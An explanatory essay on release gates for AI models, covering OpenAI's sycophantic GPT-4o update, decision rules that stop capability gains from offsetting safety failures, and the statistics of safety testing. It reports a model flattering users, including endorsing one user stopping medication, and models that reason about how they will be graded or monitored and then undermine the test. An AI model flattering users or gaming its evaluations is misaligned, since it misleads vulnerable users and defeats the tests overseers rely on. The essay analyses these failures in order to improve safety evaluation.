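# Release gates that do not let capability gains offset safety failures, and their side effects in AI development

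## What a release gate is and how AI releases are decided

A release gate is a condition that a new or updated AI model must meet before it goes to users. AI companies run many tests before a release, but a test works as a gate only if a bad result stops the release. Some gates are also non-compensatory, meaning that a model that fails one is not released, no matter how much it has improved at everything else. OpenAI had no release gate for flattery in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT.

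### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and told another that they were a divine messenger. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

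None of this showed in the results OpenAI relied on. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, thought it felt off, and opened a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy.

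OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could settle the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem, describes the company's choice between launching an update with good test results and holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update, beginning the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finishing it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

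The March version that OpenAI restored, called GG, had the same fault in a milder form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Twice in one week, the company let good results elsewhere outweigh a behavioural fault, and the second time it knew about the fault.

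OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to change the rule. It would treat problems such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and user trials looked good. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling its human testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B trials. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he also asked what such a test would have shown, which matters because a gate is only as reliable as its test.

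### From candidate to release

The process that let HH through is fairly typical of how OpenAI updates a model, and OpenAI described it in unusual detail. Engineers first train a base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down.

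Training yields a candidate, and the candidate goes through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations run it on stored sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality.
- Safety evaluations test whether it helps people who intend harm, and how it answers in high-stakes situations such as a conversation about suicide.
- For the most advanced models, further tests look for abilities that could cause severe harm, and red teams (people who attack the model on purpose) search for weaknesses.
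- Experienced staff talk to it at length, which the company calls a "vibe check".
- A small A/B test comes after the safety checks.

After testing, someone decides whether to release the model. In April 2025, only some of OpenAI's tests served as release gates, and these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had research projects on sycophancy but no release test for it.

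OpenAI has since added a stage that replays real conversations, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Engineers take past conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, cut them off before the last answer, and have the candidate model write that answer instead. They can then estimate how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), this is needed because most pre-release tests cover too few situations, resemble real use poorly and are easy to recognize as tests.

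Release has also become more gradual. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before it came out. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). A developer can place a gate at any of these stages. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put one before wide use by its own employees.

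### The vocabulary of gates

Suppose a company scores its models out of 100 on mathematics, user preference and resistance to flattery. Its current model scores 80 on all three, and a new candidate scores 95, 95 and 56. If the company decides by the average, it releases the candidate, which averages 82. This is a *compensatory rule*, because a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. If the company instead requires at least 70 for resistance to flattery, the candidate fails, and it would fail even with 100 in mathematics. A rule like this, where no other result can make up for failing a required measure, is *non-compensatory*. The requirement is the *release gate*, and 70 is its *pass mark*, the lowest score that passes. Some non-compensatory rules set a minimum for every measure, and some rank the measures in a strict order of importance.

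Those numbers illustrate the case for non-compensatory gates, since an average can rise while one of its parts falls sharply. The problem is worse with real users, because serious harm may affect very few of them. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at 560,000 people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their condition, but if a model treated every one of them badly, the average satisfaction of all users would hardly change.

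A company can set a pass mark as a fixed level or by comparison with the *incumbent*, the version already in service, which stays in service if the new one is blocked. When OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% against GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. A gate that forbade any significant worsening would have blocked the model. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a system card being a developer's report on a released model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was low and that the model "meets our safety bar". Blocking an update also leaves users with the old model's faults, as ChatGPT's users found when GG returned.

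A *regression suite* is a stored set of tests that engineers rerun on every new version to check that what used to work still works. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, that testers had found in earlier periods. A *waiver* is an authorized decision to release a model despite a failed gate. For example, an executive might waive a failed self-harm test because a fix is due the following week. The GPT-4o launch did not involve a waiver, because the testers' doubts could not block the release and so there was no failed gate to override.

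### Bad behaviour and dangerous ability

Gates on sycophancy or self-harm concern what a model tends to do. If it does the wrong thing too often, the company usually retrains it or holds it back. AI companies also have gates for what a model is able to do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. For these gates, the company has to decide whether the safeguards around the model are strong enough for its abilities. A high score on a test of hacking skill is not a defect in the model, and defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses.

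OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines capability levels called High and Critical. The company treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and released them with safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. These safeguards included classifiers that can interrupt an answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stricter protections.

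So a model can cross the policy's highest capability threshold and still be released to the public without breaking any rule, provided its safeguards are in proportion to its capability. Whether they are sufficient is a matter of judgement, which gives a company more discretion than a fixed limit on the number of bad answers would. Both kinds of gate applied to Astra. The model was so capable that the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and one of the safeguards OpenAI introduced was a set of blocking tests of the model's own behaviour.

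### Whether sycophancy now blocks a release

OpenAI did build the missing test. Three months after the promise, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some of that gain might come from the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. Early trials with real users are better evidence. Sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones, so the improvement looks real. But OpenAI presented it as progress and gave no score at which it would have held GPT-5 back.

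Later system cards cover sycophancy less. The tables of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and in the GPT-5.6 card have no heading for it. Both cards report tests of emotional reliance, which is a related but different problem, since a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally dependent. OpenAI still measures sycophancy. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reported that when the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2026, a research lead listed sycophancy among the things that had improved. OpenAI may well have an internal gate for sycophancy, but the published cards don't establish that.

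A release in August 2026 shows how hard this is to judge from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for new ChatGPT versions of two GPT-5.6 models, reports results from simulated conversations about self-harm in which an artificial user pushes the model towards unsafe answers. The share of the model's messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model on the grounds that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the simulated and real-user results differed. GPT-5.6 Sol also made about 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests.

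As in April 2025, there was a warning before launch and reassuring results from users. The reassurance was better this time because these trials measured harmful responses directly, while the GPT-4o trials had measured whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were also deliberately harder than normal use. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and a limited trial could easily miss a change in them. The card gives no pass mark for the test, so an outside reader cannot tell whether 90.1% met one, whether OpenAI waived one, or whether the test was only used to track progress.

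Publishing the pass mark would settle that question but make another more pressing, because people and models both adapt to a measure once something depends on it. After OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy discussed with Fortune (2026) how developers rerun an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. They were talking about marketing, but the same practice would get a model past a gate. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes reason, in the notes they write before answering, about how someone will grade or monitor them. In some cases the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure, and a pass obtained that way is weak evidence of how the model will treat its users.

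## Decision rules that forbid trading safety for capability

Suppose every test score is accurate and nobody has tuned a model to the tests. A company with several candidate models still needs a rule for deciding which one to release based on the scores, and the choice of rule affects which model it releases. Consider four imaginary candidates, each scored out of 100 for capability and safety. The safety score is the percentage of test conversations in which the model behaved acceptably.

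| Candidate | Capability | Safety | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 99.0 | 84.50 |
| Y | 85 | 99.2 | 92.10 |
| Z | 95 | 97.5 | 96.25 |
| W | 40 | 99.3 | 69.65 |

### Four rules and three winners

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If q₁ to qₖ are the scores of candidate x, and the weights w₁ to wₖ are positive and add up to 1, then

S(x) = w₁q₁(x) + w₂q₂(x) + … + wₖqₖ(x)

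and the company releases the candidate with the highest S. With equal weights that is Z, although Z misbehaves in 2.5% of the test conversations and Y in only 0.8%. On a 100-point scale, a failure rate three times as high costs Z just 1.7 points, while its extra capability earns it ten.

A conjunctive rule sets a pass mark t for each required measure:

accept x if q₁(x) ≥ t₁ and q₂(x) ≥ t₂ and … and qₖ(x) ≥ tₖ; otherwise reject x

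With a single pass mark of 99 for safety, the company rejects Z and accepts X, Y and W. The rule doesn't rank those three, so a company that can release only one of them needs something more. The simplest addition is to filter on safety and then maximise capability. Writing s for safety and c for capability:

among all x with s(x) ≥ t, release the one with the largest c(x)

Here the winner is Y.

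A lexicographic rule has no pass mark. It orders candidates as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then, only where those match, by the second:

x beats y if s(x) > s(y), or if s(x) = s(y) and c(x) > c(y)

Now W wins, and the company gives up 45 points of capability for a 0.1-point gain in safety. X loses under every rule because Y is better on both measures.

### How an average hides a failure

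Giving safety more weight can prevent Z from winning, but the new weight is only certain to work for the candidates the company had when it chose it. At a safety weight of 0.9, Y beats Z by 97.78 to 97.25. If the engineers then produce a fifth candidate with a safety score of 98 and a capability score of 97, its weighted sum is 97.90 and it wins, although it misbehaves two and a half times as often as Y.

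Whatever the weights, a weighted average can rank a system that fails completely on the critical measure above one that does not. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) calls this *compensatory masking* and proves it for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where one wrong decimal point can matter more than a hundred misspelt words. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let the critical measure have any weight w below 1. Give system A a score of 0 on the critical measure and 1 on everything else, so that its weighted average is 1 − w. Give system B the same score b on every measure, with b above 0 but below 1 − w. B's average is b, so A ranks higher despite having the worst possible score on the critical measure.

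The proposition establishes that such pairs exist for every set of weights, but not how often they occur. When w is close to 1, the pair in the proof is unusual because B has to be poor at everything. With two measures and weight w on safety, a less safe candidate wins exactly when its lead in capability is more than w/(1 − w) times its deficit in safety. This multiple is 1 at equal weights and 9 when w is 0.9. Safety scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale while capability scores spread out, so a capability lead can easily be more than nine times the safety deficit.

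Lonkar concludes that composite scores can rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but can't settle whether a system has met them. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, goes further and argues that no weights can make a score with a threshold equivalent to a list of required conditions, unless the designer turns the score into a set of hard constraints. To show this, Lavi constructs a case in which one condition fails but the other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold alone. This argument works for most scoring systems, but it fails if the designer sets the threshold so high that the other signals can never reach it alone.

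Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, identifies when a weighted sum of yes-or-no warnings matches a conjunctive rule, which refuses an action if any warning is active. Suppose each warning has a positive weight, and the system refuses an action when the weights of the active warnings add up to at least some threshold. If each warning sometimes occurs alone, the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, any one warning is enough to refuse at a threshold of 0.25, but no single warning is enough at 0.6. A weighted sum can therefore work as a gate, but only at settings where the absence of other warnings cannot offset an active one. Writing the gate as a sum is itself risky, because an engineer who later raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.3 removes the lowest-weighted warning's veto, perhaps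 without noticing.

Zabolotnii also points out that no decision rule can make up for a missing detector. OpenAI had no sycophancy score for GPT-4o in April 2025, so a conjunctive rule applied to the scores it did have would also have let the update through.

### What strict priority for safety costs

The lexicographic rule is the most literal version of "safety first". In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that lexicographic preferences have no utility function if both measures can vary continuously, meaning there is no way to give every option a single real number so that better options always get higher numbers.

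Suppose a function U gave a higher number to whichever model the rule ranks higher. At any safety level s, a model with capability 100 ranks above one with capability 0, so there is a gap between U(s, 0) and U(s, 100). Any model at a higher safety level ranks above both, so the gaps for different safety levels never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), and this fraction must be different for each gap. But a continuous scale has more safety levels than there are fractions, so no such U can exist.

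Real test scores come in steps, so a utility function can represent the lexicographic rule, but the weight it must give safety depends on the size of the steps. If a company reports safety to a tenth of a point and capability from 0 to 100, then 1,001 times the safety score plus the capability score gives the lexicographic order exactly, because a tenth of a point of safety outweighs the entire capability scale. If the company starts reporting safety to a hundredth of a point, the multiplier has to rise to about 10,000, even though nobody's priorities have changed.

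The rule also fails a condition called continuity, which says roughly that a tiny change in an option shouldn't turn a clear win into a clear loss. For example, one model might score 99 for safety and 100 for capability, while a second scores 0 for capability. The second model wins if its safety score is even slightly above 99, such as 99.001, but loses at exactly 99, so the decision can depend on a difference too small for any test to measure.

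A rule that puts safety strictly before capability works worse under uncertainty. Nobody knows in advance how much harm a model will do, so a release is a gamble over possible outcomes. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the natural extension of the rule to gambles, in which each option has a list of expected utilities and the decision-maker compares the lists entry by entry. If the first entry is expected safety, capability matters only when two models carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. A one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of a disaster would decide the release, whatever the models could do for medicine or for anyone's work. If the company also has the option of withholding every model, and doing so is even slightly safer, it can never release anything.

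Standard expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in 1947, rules out preferences that never trade safety for capability. Under its continuity axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Someone who accepts the axiom will take a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a large enough gain. Every company that releases a model runs some risk of harm, so in practice they all accept this trade-off.

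### What a pass mark costs

A pass mark avoids most of this. When two candidates both score above 99, the company ignores the difference between 99.2 and 99.3 and picks the more capable one, which is why Y beats W. The company can also rank the candidates consistently, with the failures at the bottom and the rest ordered by capability.

The drawback of this rule is its sharp cutoff. A candidate with a safety score of 98.9 fails, while one at 99.0 passes. Above the cutoff, extra safety doesn't affect the choice. A new candidate with a safety score of 99.0 and a capability score of 86 would beat Y, so the company would accept a quarter more failures in return for one more point of capability. The rule gives engineers a strong reason to push a model's safety score just past 99, but no reason to push it further.

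Regulators in other industries sometimes soften a hard cutoff by using two thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Risks between those levels are left to judgement. An AI company could similarly block any model with a safety score below, for example, 98.5, pass any model above 99.5, and send the rest to a review panel. For those models, though, the panel could again trade safety for capability.

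A pass mark also implies a rate of exchange between capability and safety, even if nobody writes it down. Let V(t) be the highest capability among candidates that meet a pass mark of t. In the example, V(97.5) is 95, V(99) is 85 and V(99.3) is 40. Raising the mark from 97.5 to 99 therefore lowers the highest capability by ten points, and raising it from 99.2 to 99.3 lowers it by another 45. Economists call the capability lost per extra point of safety required the *shadow price* of the constraint. Where V is smooth, it equals −dV/dt.

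With only four candidates, V falls in jumps, so the example gives only a range for how much capability a point of safety is worth. Preferring Y to Z means giving up 10 points of capability for 1.7 points of safety, and preferring Y to W means refusing to give up 45 for 0.1. If someone who makes both choices values safety at a constant rate, a point of safety must be worth between about 6 and 450 points of capability to them. The company may never have thought about where in that range the true figure lies. But it can't say that it never trades safety for capability, because it did so when it set the mark at 99 instead of 99.3.

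With a gate, the company still trades safety against capability, but it does so when it sets the mark, before it knows which candidate will fail or how impressive that candidate will be. Koessler and colleagues similarly think that limits on risk can help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A team that has just built Z will find it easy to argue that 97.5 is close enough, but would have found it harder to argue for 97.5 a year earlier.

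### Ignoring small differences in safety

Another compromise keeps safety first but ignores differences too small to matter. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules like this under the name *lexicographic semiorder*. His example, in Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the brighter of two applicants if their scores are more than 3 points apart, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. For a release, with a tolerance of ε, the rule is:

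if s(x) and s(y) differ by more than ε, choose the safer; otherwise choose the more capable

This sounds like common sense, especially when the measure is noisy. It can also produce a circle. Set ε at 0.5 and take three models:

| Model | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0 | 90 |
| B | 99.4 | 80 |
| C | 99.8 | 70 |

A and B differ by 0.4 in safety, so the company ignores the difference and prefers A for its capability. B and C also differ by 0.4, so the company prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.8, which is too much to ignore, so it prefers C to A. For each model, the company prefers one of the others, so there is no best choice.

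When a company compares each update with the incumbent, the result depends on the order in which updates arrive. If C is in service, B can replace it, and A can then replace B. These two updates raise failures from 0.2% to 1.0% of conversations, although the company would have rejected A in a direct comparison with C. This is one way safety can decline over successive releases while every update passes. If the engineers then propose C again, it replaces A and the cycle repeats.

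Choosing a different tolerance doesn't solve this, because the problem comes from comparing options in pairs. Tversky considered a broad family of rules that take the difference between two options on each measure, apply an increasing function to each difference, and add the results. The semiorder is an extreme case, in which the function for safety is zero until the difference reaches the tolerance. Tversky proved that with three or more measures, such rules avoid cycles only if every function is a straight line, in which case the rule is a weighted sum. With two measures, the functions need not be straight lines, but they must have the same shape up to a change of scale. A company that uses a rule from this family with three or more measures therefore can't play down small differences in safety and still be sure of a consistent ranking.

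It is less clear how often people make intransitive choices. In Tversky's first experiment, six of eight students made them when choosing between gambles, but Tversky had picked the eight from a group of 18 because their earlier answers suggested that they would. In a second experiment, on choosing between college applicants, no participant noticed that their own choices were inconsistent. Birnbaum (2010) later tested a variant of the semiorder and found that very few people showed the intransitive pattern it predicts. This result is less reassuring about written policies, because a script that approves updates will apply its rule every time, even when a person would drop the rule for looking silly.

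Developers can prevent cycles by scoring each model independently of its rival, using either a fixed pass mark or a comparison with one permanent reference version. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast rate of disallowed sexual content in this way. But the method protects against unsafe releases only if the company has set the acceptable rate beforehand.

### Judging a release by its expected harm

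All these rules work on test scores, which are a poor measure of harm. A model that writes a rude poem in 1% of conversations has the same failure rate as one that gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of conversations. Critics of fixed gates can fairly argue that expected harm matters more than failure rates, where expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. They can add that a company with a dozen separate pass marks has probably weighed safety differently in each, so it may block one model over a trivial fault and pass another with a serious one. If the company measured every harm in the same unit, it could put its effort where it prevents the most harm, and could account for who will have access to the model and what harm the model it would replace is already doing.

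This view has a mild and a strong version. In the mild version, the company sets a limit on total expected harm and blocks any model that exceeds it. A reduction in one kind of harm can make up for an increase in another, but greater capability does not raise the limit, so the gate is still non-compensatory with respect to capability. In the strong version, the company weighs expected harm against expected benefit, so a capable enough model can pass however high its risk.

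Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, have worked out the calculation in most detail. They want AI companies to share minimum thresholds, and for deliberate misuse they start from expected harm. For each route by which an attacker might use a model, they calculate:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once with the AI and once without it, then add up the differences over all routes. They multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower if the company vets its users, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

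For cybercrime, they start from an estimate that the world loses about $500 billion a year without AI. They then consider a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. They calculate that public access to such a model would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a reference figure they borrow loosely from California's AI safety law, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows. No one could derive that limit from a pass mark on a hacking test. By this calculation, the same model might be acceptable for a few vetted users but not for the general public.

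The standard reply is that nobody can estimate these quantities well enough to base a release on them. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, and warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They recommended using such limits to inform decisions but not determine them. Anterola and colleagues agree, and say their calculation does not determine releases.

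The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other results scale with it. At the bottom of that range, the company would have to cut attackers' access to about 7% of the public level, and at the top to about 0.7%. The researchers assumed the exposure factors and cite no source for them. On the central estimate, a company would pass if it put its vetted programme at 1% of public exposure and fail if it put it at 2%. The company itself would have to supply much of the evidence for which figure is right, such as how often false identities get through its checks.

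The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Nearly three quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where the researchers think defensive AI is most mature. They found too little evidence to give a number for biological weapons.

If defenders cancelled out all the common attacks, the estimate for public access would still be about $18 billion. With the lowest estimate of existing cybercrime as well, it would be nearly $4 billion. The conclusion that public access exceeds the $1 billion reference therefore holds up well against those two doubts, although the attack volumes and success rates are also assumptions. The method can separate very large risks from small ones, but it can't yet settle close cases, where a company is most tempted to adjust the estimate.

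Anterola and colleagues propose a simple tripwire as their threshold for hacking. If a model, within a fixed computing budget, completes the whole simulated attack often enough to rule out a zero success rate, the company must strengthen its safeguards. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended two years earlier, which was to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. That approach seems right for now, because a company can debate expected harm when it sets the threshold, while outsiders have time to check the assumptions, and then apply the threshold when a finished model is awaiting release.

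### Capped and two-stage scores

Many organisations still want one number for each system, and some recent designs try to provide it without letting good results hide a serious failure. In Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, the number is the ProofAgent Index, which rates whether an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, is ready for use. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates it. The index combines four scores out of 100, for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. With equal weights it is a geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together:

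raw score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

A very low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. An agent with three scores of 95 and one of 20 has an ordinary average of 76 and a geometric mean of 64. But the effect almost disappears when all the scores are high. The geometric mean of the capability and safety scores is 91.8 for Y and 96.2 for Z, so Z still wins comfortably.

Bousetouane recognizes that the geometric mean only limits compensation, and adds a cap:

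final score = the smaller of the raw score and the cap

The cap on an agent's score is normally 100. A critical safety failure, or another fault on a list of hard blocks, lowers the cap to just below the minimum for a favourable review. If that minimum were 70, an agent with a raw score of 94 and a critical failure might end up with 69. Missing evidence also lowers the cap, so a team can't improve an agent's score by skipping a test.

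*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. Its software first checks that each recommendation is properly recorded, rests on valid evidence, reflects the hazard, falls within the system's authority and has acceptable physical consequences. A recommendation that fails any check gets no overall score. The software then ranks those that pass every check by usefulness.

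Giving no score to an agent with a critical failure seems a better choice for a release gate than capping its score, because people will put a capped score in charts and averages. With a cap, that agent and a mediocre one can both score 69, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell them apart. Bousetouane's system labels the agent with the critical failure "Blocked", which helps as long as the label stays with the score.

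Neither a safety filter nor a cap stops a company from releasing a model that is safe and nearly useless. Lonkar's acceptance rule deals with this by adding a minimum overall score to the critical limits:

pass if S(x) ≥ τ and, for every critical error g, U_g(x) ≤ η_g

Here τ is the minimum overall score, η_g is the highest acceptable rate for error g, and U_g is a cautious estimate of that error's true rate, set above the measured rate to allow for chance. In the example, a minimum safety score of 99 and a minimum average of 75 would reject Z for its safety and W for its average, leaving X and Y. If the company raised the minimum safety score to 99.3, only W would meet it, but W's average would still be too low, so the company would have nothing to release.

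## What a passed test shows: sampling error, many gates and slow decline

Lonkar's rule sets its estimate of each error rate above the measured rate because a test covers only a sample of what a model will do. A model that misbehaves in 1% of all conversations might do so 6 times in one set of 1,000 test conversations and 14 times in another, so a model near the pass mark can pass or fail by chance.

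### False blocks and false passes

A gate can go wrong in two ways. A *false block* stops a model that meets the standard, and a *false pass* lets through one that doesn't. Suppose the standard is that a model may misbehave in at most 1% of conversations. A sound candidate has a true rate of 0.8% and a bad one has a true rate of 1.5%, but the company sees only how often each fails in 1,000 test conversations. The chance of each mistake depends on the pass mark:

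| Failures allowed in 1,000 | Chance of blocking the sound model | Chance of passing the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 55% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 13 | 3% | 36% |

Moving the pass mark makes one error less likely and the other more likely. A larger test can make both less likely. With 10,000 conversations and a limit of 110 failures, the chance of each error is less than 0.1%.

A drug trial usually puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who needs strong evidence to reject the starting assumption that the drug has no effect. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), warns that failing to reject an assumption doesn't show that it is true, because the trial may have been too small.

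A release gate is safer if the company treats an update as unacceptable until the evidence shows otherwise, because a small test then makes the gate harder to pass. Some companies may instead assume that an update is as safe as the incumbent and block it only when a test finds a statistically significant decline. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the company tests each version in 1,000 conversations. The difference will reach significance at the usual 5% level only about half the time. With 100 conversations each, the update would pass more than nine times in ten, so a team could improve its chances by testing less.

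### What zero failures can show

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three*: after no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

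A model that gets through 1,000 test conversations without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million conversations. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean trials. Random sampling is especially likely to miss problems that affect few people. A random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users has about an even chance of including none of the 0.07% in whom OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is a good reason to write tests specifically for such situations.

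Requiring zero failures also blocks good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a third of the bound, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 trials.

The 30,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test result with a *prior*, a statement of what was already known about the failure rate. They also point out that priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 1,000 clean trials, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected total of about 10,000 failures in ten million conversations, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 5,000.

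An estimate of this kind is better for planning, such as deciding how many people a company needs to handle complaints. For a gate, the upper bound seems safer, because a team that wants to release its model could otherwise choose a favourable prior.

### How many independent trials a test contains

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, but developers often write many test prompts from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of reusing templates with a small mathematics model and school problems generated from templates. When a test's 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval didn't widen to match, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

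Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of problems per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7 for ten variants, so the 100 problems were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. With the same correlation, a safety test of 1,000 prompts from 100 templates would be equivalent to about 130 independent trials. If it found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 2.3% instead of 0.3%.

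The correlation varies a lot between tests. Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between tasks from the same project on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with tasks from 12 software projects. A company therefore has to measure the correlation for each test, but it can often use results it already has. Data from ten earlier systems were enough to predict closely how much a typical new system's score would vary, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

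The usual formula for error bars also makes them too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula is at its worst when there are no failures. After 50 clean trials it gives an error bar of zero, as if the model could never fail, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate.

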